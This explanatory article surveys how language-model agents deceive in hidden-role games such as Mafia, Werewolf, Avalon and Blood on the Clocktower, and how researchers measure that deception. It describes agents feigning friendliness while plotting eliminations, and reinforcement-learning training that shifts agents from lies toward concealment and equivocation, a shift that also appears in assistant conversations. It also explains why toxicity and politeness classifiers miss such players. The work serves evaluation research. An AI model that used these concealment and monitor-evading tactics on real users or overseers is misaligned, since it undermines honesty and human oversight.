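# How language-model agents hide hostile or strategic intent in deception games, and how to measure it

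## Hidden-role games and what it means to hide intent in them

In a social deduction game, a few players have secret roles and the rest try to identify them through talk and votes. The best known is Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff devised in the late 1980s as a psychology student at Moscow State University. Researchers now also run the game with language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, as players. Each model writes messages to the others and votes. A model used this way is an agent because it pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own words and moves.

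Secret roles give some agents a reason to mislead the others, and the researcher knows from the start which agents those are. Such an agent can send friendly messages to the group while planning, in text the group never sees, to turn the vote against one of its members. Measuring that planning requires knowing the rules, what the agents read and write during a game, and the differences between a few easily confused terms.

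### The rules of a seven-player game

In an example game of Mafia with seven players, two are Mafia and know each other. The other five are the town: a detective, a doctor and three villagers. Each town player knows only their own role. A moderator deals the roles in secret and then runs the game in alternating nights and days.

At night the two Mafia players agree on a victim. The doctor picks one player to protect, and nobody dies if that player is the victim. The detective picks one player and learns that player's role. In the morning the moderator announces who died. The survivors talk in messages that everyone can see, and then vote. The player with the most votes leaves the game, the moderator reveals their role, and the next night begins.

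The town wins when both Mafia players are out. The Mafia wins as soon as its members equal the remaining town players in number, because the town can then no longer outvote it. In a seven-player game, if the doctor never guesses right, the first night leaves two Mafia players against four town players. If the town then votes out one of its own, it is two against three, and the second night makes it two against two. A correct first vote followed by a wrong second one also ends in a Mafia win, at one against one. The Mafia therefore wins if it can steer either of the first two votes onto an innocent player.

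Versions of Mafia differ on whether the Mafia can talk in private. In *Putting the Con in Context*, Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022) ran games with human players in which the Mafia could chat secretly at night. In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) allow no private messages, so Mafia allies in the full game can coordinate only through hints and votes. A night chat gives researchers a second place to look for a plan.

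Werewolf is the same game with werewolves in place of the Mafia and a seer in place of the detective. In the video game Among Us, hidden Impostors kill Crewmates on a map where others may see them. Players can talk only in meetings, and the crew can also win by finishing a list of tasks. The map helps researchers study lies because they can check the game's log to see whether a player was in the room they named. Rules also vary between versions of each game. In the version of Werewolf in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), there are eight players, a tied vote removes nobody, and the doctor may not protect the same player two nights in a row.

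### How a language model plays

A program, usually called the engine, takes the moderator's place. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) describes a testbed for seven-player Mafia in which the engine stores every role and controls which messages each player receives. The models retain nothing between requests, so each time an agent has to act, the engine sends it a prompt containing its role, the rules, the history of the game as that player has seen it, and the current task, such as writing a message or casting a vote.

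The opening text for a player can be short. In *MINDGAMES* (2026), a competition for language-model agents, one Mafia player's text contains only its number, role, team and teammates, the aim of the game, and four valid targets for the first night. *MINDGAMES* sets no tone for the talk that follows; players may "speak freely". The agent chooses its victim by writing a number in square brackets.

Costa and Vicente's game, Mini-Mafia, has four players and a fixed first night, after which a mafioso, a detective and a villager hold two rounds of discussion and vote. The prompt is about 800 words long and gives the rules and win conditions, followed by a section labelled as the player's memory. The mafioso's memory begins with its role and the name of the player it killed. The engine adds each public message to everyone's memory in order. An agent must begin its reply with its message in double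 quotation marks, and may add reasoning after a line break. Messages are cut off at 200 characters. If the agent gets the format wrong, the other players see a notice that it stayed silent.

In *Game Arena*, each agent returns, in separate fields, reasoning that no other player sees and an action, which may be a chat message, a vote or the use of a special ability. On later turns, the log includes the agent's own earlier reasoning, so on the second day it can still see a plan it formed on the first. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) uses a similar layout for a text version of Among Us. Its agents write a condensed memory, a record of their thinking and an action, and during meetings the only action available is speaking. Such text is generally called private reasoning, and its form and reliability vary.

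How to interpret a measurement from these games depends partly on whether the prompt mentions deception and whether the agents' language is filtered. Costa and Vicente tell every agent to help its team win "whether through persuasion, deduction, deception, or careful timing", so an agent that lies in their game is partly following instructions. Milkowski and Weninger aimed for deception that arises from the goals of the game, without an explicit instruction to deceive. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use a rule-based filter that intercepts violent or inappropriate language, so an aggression score based on their transcripts may miss some of what the agents produced.

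### Hostility, hostile intent and strategic intent

Overt hostility is aggression visible in the wording of a message, such as insults, threats or sneering. Hostile intent is a plan to bring about an outcome that harms another player, however politely the agent pursues it. Strategic intent is broader and covers any plan to change what others believe or do to serve the agent's own goal, whether or not it harms anyone.

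A player's words can differ greatly from their plan. In one invented turn, Vera and Tom are the Mafia, Paul died in the night, and Iris, a villager, is becoming suspicious.

| Vera's private reasoning | Vera's public message |
|---|---|
| Iris has spotted that Tom and I both avoided talking about Paul. By tomorrow she will have worked it out. If I attack her, people will look at me. I'll praise her, get the others wondering how she knows so much, and let somebody else propose the vote. | Good point, Iris, and thanks for keeping us organised. You seem to have a clearer picture of last night than the rest of us. Would you mind taking us through how you got there? |

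The right-hand column contains no insult or accusation, and a program that scores text for politeness would probably rate it highly. The left-hand column is a plan to get Iris out of the game. Vera's turn has hostile and strategic intent but no overt hostility.

An agent can also use hostile wording without hostile intent. *Revac* (2026) presents an agent that plays Mafia and adjusts its tone to its purpose. Its tone is aggressive and demanding when it pressures a suspect, and one sample line begins "Player 3, your silence is deafening." A villager could write that line simply to get a quiet player talking and gain information, without being set on eliminating that player.

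Players on the town's side often have strategic intent without being hostile. For example, a doctor may let others mistake them for an ordinary villager so that the Mafia will not kill them at night. The doctor is managing what the other players believe, but this harms no one on the town's side.

Under the definition above, villagers can have hostile intent as well as Mafia, because a villager who sets out to remove a suspect plans an outcome that harms another player. The villager can announce this plan and give the real reason for it, whereas Vera has to hide her reason, which is that Iris is about to catch her. A scheme that only marks whether a plan to harm exists will flag many honest players, so it also has to record whether the agent hid the plan or the reason for it.

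### Deception and its three forms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. By this definition, a lie that nobody believes is only an attempt to deceive. Deception also requires intent, so a villager who is honestly wrong about Iris and persuades the whole table has misled the other players without deceiving them. This happens often in Mafia.

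Under this definition, a person can deceive without saying anything false, by implying something false with a true sentence, asking a question, or keeping quiet. Ibraheem and colleagues define a falsehood as a statement that is not true, a lie as a statement the speaker does not believe, and deception as the act of convincing another person to hold a false belief. Falsehoods and lies are kinds of statements, but the intent to deceive belongs to the speaker, so checking each sentence for truth will miss some deceivers and flag some honest players.

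Philosophers disagree about borderline cases of deception, and two of their disputes come up in almost every game. One concerns claims that the speaker has no idea are true or false, as when a Mafia player assures the group that the doctor is dead without knowing either way. On the traditional definition this is not deception, because the player does not believe the claim is false. The philosopher Thomas Carson has offered a definition on which the speaker need not believe the claim is false, as long as they do not believe it is true. On that definition, the player's claim is deception if the doctor is alive.

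It is harder to decide whether silence counts as deception. Some philosophers hold that preventing someone from learning a truth deceives them, while others hold that it only leaves them ignorant, not mistaken. If the villagers already believe Vera is one of them, her silence about her role sustains a false belief. If they have no opinion of her yet, it is less clear that she has deceived anyone. Annotators have to decide how to treat silence before they label the transcripts, because every Mafia player is silent about its role from the start, and a rule that counted all such silence as deception would mark every one of their turns as deceptive.

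Research on AI often defines deception without reference to intention. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" by a system that is pursuing something other than the truth. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), likewise describes systems that induce false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit themselves. Researchers can apply such definitions without first settling the separate dispute over whether a model playing a role has intentions at all. The word "systematic" is important in the 2023 definition because an honest player's mistakes should not keep falling in that player's favour. A pattern over many games can therefore stand in for evidence of intention. A single message can't show such a pattern, so to label one turn as deceptive, a researcher needs some sign of a plan as well as an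 effect on belief. The obvious place to look for that sign is the agent's private reasoning.

Researchers often classify ways of deceiving using interpersonal deception theory, which David Buller and Judee Burgoon introduced in 1996. In *Interpersonal deception*, Buller, Burgoon and colleagues trace the forms of deception to differences in how a sender controls the information in a message. The three forms are falsification (stating what is false), withholding (leaving out what matters) and equivocation (being misleadingly vague). Milkowski and Weninger, like much of the literature, call withholding "concealment", a word that can also mean hiding one's intent in general.

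Their examples come from Among Us. An Impostor who has just killed somebody in Electrical and says "I was in Medbay the whole time" is falsifying. "I finished my tasks quickly" is withholding if the speaker leaves out a killing that took place nearby. "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened" is equivocation because it sounds cooperative but commits the speaker to very little, and it may be technically true.

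Equivocation is hard to label because honest players also equivocate when they are unsure. Ibraheem and colleagues quote a Mafia player who told the group "It's a little early to tell." A villager could have written this honestly, but this player knew everyone's role. Since the words would be the same in both cases, the label depends on what the speaker knew.

Players also change how they deceive as the conversation goes on, as the theory predicts. EBSCO's *Interpersonal deception theory* describes deception as an exchange in which people adapt to each other's reactions. Costa and Vicente print a short game that shows this. Bob, the mafioso, has killed Charlie. He opens with "Terrible about Charlie" and proposes asking who spoke to Charlie last, without revealing that he is the killer. Diana, the detective, then tells the group that she has investigated Bob and he is the mafioso. Bob calls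 her claim "suspiciously convenient" and says he will vote for her. He has moved from withholding information to casting doubt on a statement he knows is true. The remaining player, Alice, says she is leaning towards believing Diana but votes against her, and the Mafia wins.

### Why open anger is a bad move

The rules of Mafia don't forbid rudeness, but it can count against a player in the vote. A small calculation, using weights invented for illustration, shows how this could work.

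Suppose a game has seven players, two of them Mafia. All seven are alive because the doctor saved the first victim, and nobody has any evidence. Each player has a weight for how suspicious they seem, and their chance of being voted out is that weight divided by the total. If everyone has a weight of 1, each player's chance is 1 in 7, or 14%. If one player writes something angry and the others find that player twice as suspicious, the total becomes 8 and the angry player's chance rises to 2 in 8, or 25%. If that player is Mafia, the chance that the vote removes a Mafia player rises from 2 in 7 (29%) to 3 in 8 (38%).

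Even if an angry accusation hurts its target, a calm one can work better for the accuser. Suppose any accusation doubles the target's weight, whatever its tone. A calm accuser keeps a weight of 1, so the total is 8, the target's chance is 25% and the accuser's is 12.5%. An angry accuser's weight also doubles, so the total is 9 and each of them has a 2 in 9 chance, or 22%. The calm accusation gives the target a higher chance and the accuser a lower one, which is roughly what Vera worked out.

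Players in real games follow arguments and each other rather than voting at random, and an angry villager may sometimes seem more sincere. The calculation shows only that players are under pressure to hide anger if anger does attract suspicion. *MafiaPersona*, a benchmark in which seven agents play Mafia with assigned personas (characters or sets of traits written into their instructions), relies on a similar pressure. Its game mechanics make an agent less likely to survive if its speech reveals its traits.

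Villagers are also under pressure to stay calm, because if one is voted out for sounding angry, the Mafia gets the one wrong vote it needs. Since both sides have reason to stay calm, a calm message is weak evidence of its author's role. The Mafia has a further reason to be pleasant during the day, because it kills at night and doesn't have to say anything publicly to do so.

The game engine records every role, but Karpov and colleagues point out that an agent's public claims may differ from the assessment it gives when a researcher asks it privately. A surface measure is any score computed from public speech alone, such as toxicity, sentiment or politeness. It therefore depends entirely on the record in which a deceiving agent has the most reason to hide its intent.

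## Choosing a game, and how agents have deceived in each

A game's rules determine who may talk to whom, which claims a researcher can check against the log, whether an agent can win without lying, and how long it has to maintain a false story. They therefore affect how much agents deceive and how much of that deception a researcher can find afterwards. They also partly explain why studies published in 2026 reached very different conclusions about how well language models deceive.

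### How the rules limit what a game can show

Games differ in how freely players can talk. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) uses Avalon, in which a good majority tries to complete missions and a hidden evil minority tries to sabotage them. Each player spoke once about each proposed team, in a fixed order, and the prompt asked for about two sentences at most. These limits make transcripts easy to compare, but they leave an agent little room for a cover story and give a text classifier little text to score.

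Removing discussion from a game can change who wins. Imran had language models play Coup, a card game in which players keep their cards face down and can claim the powers of cards they don't hold, with and without discussion. Results with discussion roughly followed the models' general reasoning ability, but without it, gemini-2.5-flash seemed to beat gpt-5-mini. A ranking of models from a game with discussion may therefore not hold when they can bluff only through their moves. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues built their Werewolf engine so that researchers can test such effects one at a time. Players can speak in turn or all at once, and vote in turn or all at once, without changes to the other rules.

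A second difference is how much the game engine can verify. It always has a record of the roles, but it can't always be used to check whether a statement is honest. In Secret Hitler, a liberal majority faces a fascist minority that includes Hitler. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) describes how a president secretly draws three policy cards, discards one and passes two to a chancellor, who discards another and plays the last. A fascist president can discard a liberal card and blame the result on chance.

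The standard deck has 11 fascist cards and 6 liberal ones. On the first draw, all three cards are fascist 24% of the time (165 of 680 combinations), and exactly two are fascist 49% of the time (330 of 680). A president who draws two fascist cards and one liberal card can discard the liberal one and falsely claim to have drawn three fascist cards. Honest presidents often have to make the same claim, so the other players can't tell whether it is a lie. Researchers can tell if the game engine logs the draw.

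In Blood on the Clocktower, a party game similar to Mafia, good players can receive false information under the rules. A good player who repeats it says something untrue without lying. A researcher therefore has to compare each claim with what the game engine told that player, as well as with the true state of the game.

Some roles require lying, while others only allow it. In Avalon, the members of an approved team each secretly play a success or fail card, and one fail card is usually enough to make the mission fail. Good players must play success, but evil players may play either, so each success card from an evil player records a decision not to sabotage yet. In Secret Hitler, the player with the Hitler role can win by becoming chancellor once three fascist policies are in force, and Bauer notes that the best way to do this is to act like the most agreeable liberal at the table. A model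 that is cooperative by default can act this way without planning to deceive. R1 Distill 70B, an open-weight reasoning model, won 97% of its games as Hitler but 59% as an ordinary Fascist, a role that calls for more active manipulation.

The honest side may also have reasons to lie. The LessWrong post *hidden role games as a trusted model eval* recommends One Night Ultimate Werewolf, in which some roles can swap other players' roles without their knowledge. Players are then unsure which side they are on, and even the town has an incentive to lie. This makes the game a richer test of reasoning, but it also makes hostile intent harder to measure, because a lie no longer points to a hostile role.

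Whether a game can reveal a conspiracy depends on who plays on the hidden team. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) gives every evil seat to copies of one model, which can whisper to each other. Bauer puts one model among four simple programs, so a model playing a fascist has a program as its only teammate. The prompt also matters. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tell their agents to put the team's victory above their own survival, so an agent that sacrifices itself is partly following instructions.

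Longer games give agents time to earn trust before they betray it. Ellawela extended this across games by having the same five agents play Avalon 50 times in a row. After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote notes about each other for use in later games. These notes described one player, Bob, as "straightforward" 27 times after games he had played as good and never after games he had played as evil. Because the agents already knew Bob's role when they wrote the notes, this pattern could reflect hindsight rather than an ability to read him.

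The notes still seem to have influenced later play. In games 21 to 50, the two players with the most favourable notes joined approved teams 150 times, compared with 103 for the two with the least favourable. All five agents ran on the same model, so these reputations can't reflect lasting differences in ability. They probably came from the roles each player happened to receive and what the others wrote about them. An agent with a good reputation has an advantage when it is given an evil role, which a single game would not show. In game 35, Bob warned the others that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

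### From Cicero to Werewolf Arena

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, had already caused sharp disagreement over what counts as deception by a game-playing agent. It reached human level at Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then move their armies simultaneously, so anyone can break a promise. Its designers aimed to make it largely honest. A planner chose the moves Cicero intended to make, and a dialogue model wrote messages to match them.

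Park, Goldstein and colleagues argued in *AI Deception* that Cicero deceived people anyway. In one of their examples Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend that area, and once England believed this, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero made the agreement with Germany before the promise to England, so a later change of plan is a poor defence of this broken promise. That defence fits many other broken promises in Diplomacy, because a planner that revises its moves every turn will sometimes break promises that matched its plans when it made them.

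Hoodwinked (Aidan O'Gara, 2023) studies deception in a text game played by language models. Players search a house for a key while one of them, the killer, tries to murder the others without being seen. After each murder, the survivors talk and vote on whom to banish. When GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the killer, they often denied the crime and accused another player. The more advanced model was the more effective killer in 18 of 24 pairwise comparisons. O'Gara concluded that the more advanced models were more persuasive in discussion, because their other actions did not explain the advantage.

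In Werewolf Arena (2024), Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen replaced the fixed speaking order with bids based on how much each agent wanted the next turn, so researchers could record when an agent chose to stay silent. Other researchers have since built testbeds on Among Us, including one for detecting deception from a model's internal activations. In another, by Milkowski and Weninger, equivocation was more common than outright lying, according to *Lies We Can See* (2026).

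### Two plots in Blood on the Clocktower

The 2026 studies of Blood on the Clocktower, Secret Hitler and Avalon differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Blood on the Clocktower | Secret Hitler | Avalon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | Five open-weight models with 12 to 70 billion parameters | GPT-5.1 |
| Other players | Copies of the same model as teammates and of another as opponents | Four programs that track reputations | Copies of the same model |
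| Games | 386 | At least 100 per model | 188, of which 18 compare levels of reasoning |
| Evidence of deception | Wins, and transcripts of selected games | Whether a model reading the game can guess the role | Whether evil players let early missions succeed |

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, spent about $20,000 on the Clocktower benchmark. In each game, the evil team knows its members and protects its leader, the Demon, who kills a player every night. The good team has to find and execute the Demon. As of November 5, 2026, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, ranked first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Under the Elo formula, that lead gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−430/400)), or about 92%.

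In one game Patel describes, Astra played the evil team and Claude Opus 5.5 the good team. The Demon, Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who the evil players might be. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, whose power works even if the Baron is dead. Alex whispered to Harper, suggesting that Harper accuse him. Harper did, and the good team executed Alex. A good player then used the Undertaker's power, which reveals the role of an executed player, and announced that Alex had been evil. This convinced the good team that Harper was the Investigator. Harper became the most trusted player, kept killing at night, and won.

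In another game, Opus 5.5 played the evil team and Opus 4.6 the good team. This time Harper was the Saint, a good player whose execution makes the good team lose immediately. The good players had correctly focused their suspicion on Jules, the Demon, but they did not know that one of Jules's teammates, whom Patel calls the heiress, would become the new Demon if Jules died.

The heiress joined the call to execute Jules, on the condition that the village execute Harper the next day if the game continued. This sounded reasonable because the Demon's death normally ends the game. If the game continued, that would suggest that Jules had been innocent and that Harper, who had pushed for the execution, was an evil player pretending to be the Saint. Harper agreed. Jules used his last words to tell the village to remember that Harper had lied.

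| Plot | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| The sacrificed teammate | Alex, in a whisper: "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper." | The Undertaker: "Alex was the Baron. So Harper's ping was real" |
| The heiress | In its own reasoning: "If Jules gets four votes and is executed, I'd become the Imp" (a Demon) | To the village: "Kill him! He's the Demon!" and later "Harper goes tomorrow, no more excuses." |

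These plots relied largely on true information. Alex was evil, and the Undertaker reported this honestly. Harper's cover depended on one false claim, that Harper was the Investigator. A program that checked each statement separately would have credited Harper with a correct accusation. The heiress was also right that Jules was the Demon, but it deceived by withholding the fact that the role would pass to a teammate.

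The heiress was openly aggressive, so its messages would probably have scored high for hostile wording. But its harshest attack was on Jules, a teammate who went along with the plan, so an analyst who inferred the target from the harshest words would have picked the wrong player.

The private lines also differ in who could see them. Harper received Alex's whisper and acted on it, so it is part of the play. The heiress wrote its line as reasoning that no other player could see, and a researcher has to establish separately how far to trust such text. Patel chose both games as illustrations, so they don't indicate how often models devise such plots.

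We can't answer that from the Elo ranking either, because it combines skill at lying with skill at catching liars. In a second-hand account of the benchmark, *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, Blanco (2026) reports that OpenAI's lead comes from its models' play on the good side, where they are more sceptical of isolated evidence. Blanco also reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are almost level on the evil side. If so, the 430-point gap is a poor measure of how much better Astra deceives.

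Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, shows how such a gap can arise. It gives Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro nearly identical ratings, 1747 and 1743, but Kimi wins 74% of its games as evil and MiMo 58%. The models have played only 34 and 26 matches, so chance could account for much of that difference. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues avoided both problems in their Werewolf tournament by using 31,472 games to estimate each model's contribution separately for every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a negative estimated contribution as the Seer, who has to share private information without attracting suspicion.

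### Leaked secrets and delayed sabotage

Bauer's models were much less convincing as conspirators. To measure how well they hid, Bauer had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, read each game after every round and guess the hidden player's role. The player scored 1 if the guess was "liberal" or "unknown", 0 if it was correct, and 0.5 if Llama mistook an ordinary Fascist for Hitler or the reverse. Bauer calls the average score the Deception Retention Rate. For example, if Llama guessed "unknown", "liberal", "fascist" and "Hitler" for a player with the Hitler role, that player would score (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or 62.5%.

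The rate of successful deception fell as the games went on. Some of this fall has little to do with skill, because the reader has almost no evidence at the start and often answers "unknown", which counts as successful deception. A quiet player can also score well by giving the reader no evidence.

The differences between models are more informative. Models that reason at length before they answer did worse than Llama 3.3 70B, even though they won more games overall. One cause was that some of their reasoning ended up in the public chat, especially with Qwen 3 32B. Sometimes the model included it in a message by accident. At other times a length limit cut the reasoning off before its end marker, and the text went out as speech. That is partly a fault in the software that separates reasoning from speech, so not every leak should count as a failure to plan. It is worth searching the public messages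 for stray reasoning before scoring them.

Hidden players also tended to be friendlier. As a fascist, Llama 3.3 70B used more compliments, encouragement and offers of alliance, while as a liberal it appealed more to evidence. We would expect this pattern from polite players with hostile plans, but the evidence for it is weak. A language model assigned the labels, and when Bauer compared ten candidate models with human annotators on a simpler set of labels, the best model's F1 score was only 0.12 out of 1. The human labels were themselves inconsistent.

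Bauer also compared the models with experienced human players, whose games lasted 12.9 rounds on average, compared with about 8 for the models. Bauer attributes the difference to models agreeing too readily. Gemma 3 12B voted for 95% of proposed governments, while humans voted for 53%. However, the models played in groups of five and most of the human games had seven players, which could explain some of the difference in length.

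The four programs at the table limit what these results can show about persuasion. They choose their actions using reputation scores, which they update based on other players' actions, such as enacting a policy. A model's speeches therefore had little chance of changing the programs' votes.

Ellawela's Avalon games produced more patient deception. An evil player can let early missions succeed, gain the others' trust, and sabotage a later mission when more is at stake. In one game, an evil player named Eve passed missions 1 and 3 before sabotaging. Ellawela ran GPT-5.1 at low, medium, and high reasoning settings, where it reasoned for an average of 7.5, 37.5, and 107 seconds before each decision, and counted the games in which evil players passed early missions.

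| Reasoning setting | Games with early passes |
|---|---|
| Low | 0 of 6 |
| Medium | 5 of 6 |
| High | 4 of 6 |
| Low, in the study's other five-player games | 27 of 76 |

The study's main comparison, 75% against 36%, is between the 12 games at the medium and high settings and the 76 other games at the low setting. Within the 18-game experiment, the difference is larger, at 9 of 12 against 0 of 6. If the games were independent, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (Fisher's exact test). But they were not independent, because the agents remembered earlier games and could repeat a trick that had worked. The high setting also produced no more early passes than the medium one. More reasoning may well encourage this strategy, but six games per setting are too few to show by how much.

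An early pass is also an ambiguous sign of intent. On a two-person mission, the innocent member would know who played a fail card, so passing may be caution. It could also come from a model's general tendency to cooperate. To call it a plan to betray, a researcher would need to find that plan in the agent's reasoning or see the same timing across many games.

### Why the studies disagree

The most obvious difference is the models. Bauer tested open-weight models that were already well behind the frontier when the paper appeared, and points out that proprietary models might deceive better. In Patel's benchmark, seven months of releases brought a 430-point gain. So we shouldn't assume that Bauer's finding that models are poor at sustained deception applies to the strongest models of late 2026.

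Prompts and software explain some of the rest. More reasoning went with more patient play in Ellawela's games, but when Bauer told Llama 3.3 70B to write out its thoughts before acting, its win rate as a Fascist fell by about 23 percentage points. The interventions differ, since GPT-5.1 has a built-in setting for how long it reasons, whereas Llama 3.3 70B was only told to think step by step. Bauer suggests that the extra text confused the model or crowded out important information. Giving it excerpts from a strategy guide also lowered its Fascist win rate, by about 21 points.

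The games also reward different strategies. In Clocktower, teammates can plot together in whispers, while Avalon's secret cards let a saboteur wait before acting. In Secret Hitler, a pleasant player can win as Hitler while doing very little. The studies also defined success differently, as winning the game, keeping a reader from guessing a role, or delaying sabotage. Because the model, prompt, game and measure all changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed to the results. Running the same current model through all three games, with model-driven opponents in each, would help considerably to separate their effects.

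### What agents learn when training rewards them for winning

All the agents described so far in these three games used models as their developers had released them. Researchers have also trained models on the games with reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many times and the training makes choices that led to reward more likely. This shows which kinds of deception help a model win when nobody tells it how to deceive.

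*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on Werewolf and two other hidden-role games. The model first learned to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. It was then trained by reinforcement learning against a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, with a reward based on whether its side won and a penalty for malformed moves. Its win rate on the three games rose from 33% to 57% after imitation and to 81% after reinforcement learning. On three games it had never trained on, its win rate rose from 39% to 54%.

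The hidden players changed how they deceived. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, labelled their speeches, and He and colleagues kept a label only if its supporting quotation appeared in the text.

| Share of hidden players' speeches | Before training | After imitation | After 180 training steps | After 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses a player the speaker knows is innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
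| States something the speaker knows is false | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |

The agents moved from factual claims that the game record could refute, such as "I was the Seer last night", to accusations that it could not, such as "I find Iris suspicious". A researcher who counted only false statements would have concluded that training made the agents more honest, even though the share of speeches framing innocent players roughly doubled.

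He and colleagues found a similar shift outside the games when they tested the model on AI-LieDar, a set of assistant conversations in which the model has a reason to conceal bad news. Between the end of imitation and the last training step, outright falsehoods fell from 47% to 31% of conversations. Concealment and equivocation rose from 27% to 45%, and the share of truthful answers did not change significantly.

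The model's gains at hiding did not carry over to a new opponent. On the hidden side, its win rate against Gemma-3-27B rose from 52% after imitation to 74% after 180 steps of reinforcement learning, but its win rate against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played in training, stayed at 37.5%. Its gains on the majority side did carry over, and its win rate there against Qwen rose from 41% to 57%. The model had apparently learned to deceive one particular opponent, so tests of a trained deceiver should include opponents it did not train against.

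The model's behavior also changed during training, so a study of only one stage would have given quite a different picture of how it deceives. At 120 steps, partway through training, 45% of the hidden players' speeches were near-copies of something an opponent had said, which may have helped them blend in. By 240 steps this had fallen to 3%. Over the last 60 steps, the model kept improving on the games it trained on, but its win rate on unfamiliar games dropped from 54% to 45%.

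Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* that winning was a much less reliable training signal. In their Werewolf runs, the average reward peaked at 0.88 and then fell to 0.38. A win or loss comes at the end of a long conversation and depends on many other players, so it gives little indication of which message helped. To reduce this problem, He and colleagues started from imitation and played each deal eight times, so that they could compare results under the same starting conditions. This may explain why their training was steadier, although their results on unfamiliar games still varied from run to run.

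Zhang and colleagues had more success when they rewarded a specific effect on other players. In One Night Werewolf, the Minion knows who the Werewolf is and wins with the werewolf team. The researchers rewarded the model playing the Minion when the other players voted for an innocent player it had chosen and spared the Werewolf. All five models they tested got better at this, but the gains varied. The rate at which votes hit the chosen target rose by 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B and by 2.1% for Qwen3-4B.

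Rewarding only wins did work for one role in Avalon, the Assassin. If the good team completes its missions, the Assassin can still win for the evil side by naming Merlin, a good player who secretly knows who is evil. As training went on, the Assassin won more often and wrote less. It often gave short replies agreeing with the others during discussions and votes, and saved its decisive move, naming Merlin, for the end. Those replies would score as almost free of hostility in tone, although the agent was trying to identify and kill another player.

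## Scoring public speech: what tone and wording show and miss

A researcher with only the public transcript would have to identify a player like the Avalon Assassin from short, agreeable replies. The usual tools are toxicity and sentiment classifiers, politeness scores, speech-act coding, and language models used to identify a suspect from the transcript. Each tool works only if hostile and innocent players differ in the feature it scores.

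### What the usual measures compute

A toxicity classifier is trained on messages that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, and then scores new messages. The best-known one is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017. It gives each message a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive others out of the conversation.

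Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and several of the limits they describe in *Bye Bye Perspective API* affect game transcripts. Perspective scores each text without the conversation around it and ignores everything after the first 501 characters. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of readers would object, so each study has to choose its own cut-off. The tool also misses implicit hate speech, which readers recognise only with background knowledge. Recognising a hostile move in Mafia often takes background knowledge too. For example, "I'd like to hear more from Iris" seems harmless unless the reader knows that the speaker wants her eliminated.

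Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing a record of the changes. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, so two studies can disagree because they ran at different times. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on December 31, 2026. New studies need another classifier, and nobody will be able to rerun the old studies after the service ends. With any replacement for Perspective, it is worth saving the model version, the raw scores and the cut-off.

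Sentiment classifiers label sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Word-list methods are simpler and count the words in a message that belong to a category such as aggression or certainty.

Many politeness scores draw on the work of Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who described how people soften acts that threaten someone's public image, such as criticisms and requests. They distinguished four strategies, which a player who wants votes against Iris could use as follows:

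- Bald on-record speech is direct: "Vote for Iris."
- Positive politeness stresses common ground: "We're all on the same side here, so let's vote for Iris."
- Negative politeness plays down the imposition: "Sorry to ask, but could you consider Iris?"
- Off-record speech only hints: "Some people know a lot about last night."

Speech-act coding sorts utterances by what the speaker is doing with them. Directives try to get others to act ("Let's all check Electrical next"). Representatives, called fact-asserting speech here, claim that something is true ("I saw Red in Storage"). Commissives commit the speaker to do something, expressives convey a feeling, and declarations change a situation by announcing the change, as when a host ejects a player.

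A researcher can also give a language model the transcript with the roles removed and ask it to name the suspects. If the transcript includes votes and deaths, the model can use those as well, so its guesses don't measure speech alone.

Most of these tools would probably miss Vera, the Mafia player who thanked Iris for keeping everyone organised while planning to have her voted out.

| Measure | A hostile player stands out by | Likely result for Vera's message |
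|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Being rude or threatening | Close to 0 |
| Sentiment | Sounding negative | Positive |
| Politeness | Being blunt | Polite, with thanks and "would you mind" |
| Speech acts | Using a different mix of acts from innocent players | A directive, because it ends in a request |
| Model reading the transcript | Behaving as the model expects deceivers to behave | Suspicious, if the model picks up the hint about Iris |

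### Speech acts and evasion in Among Us

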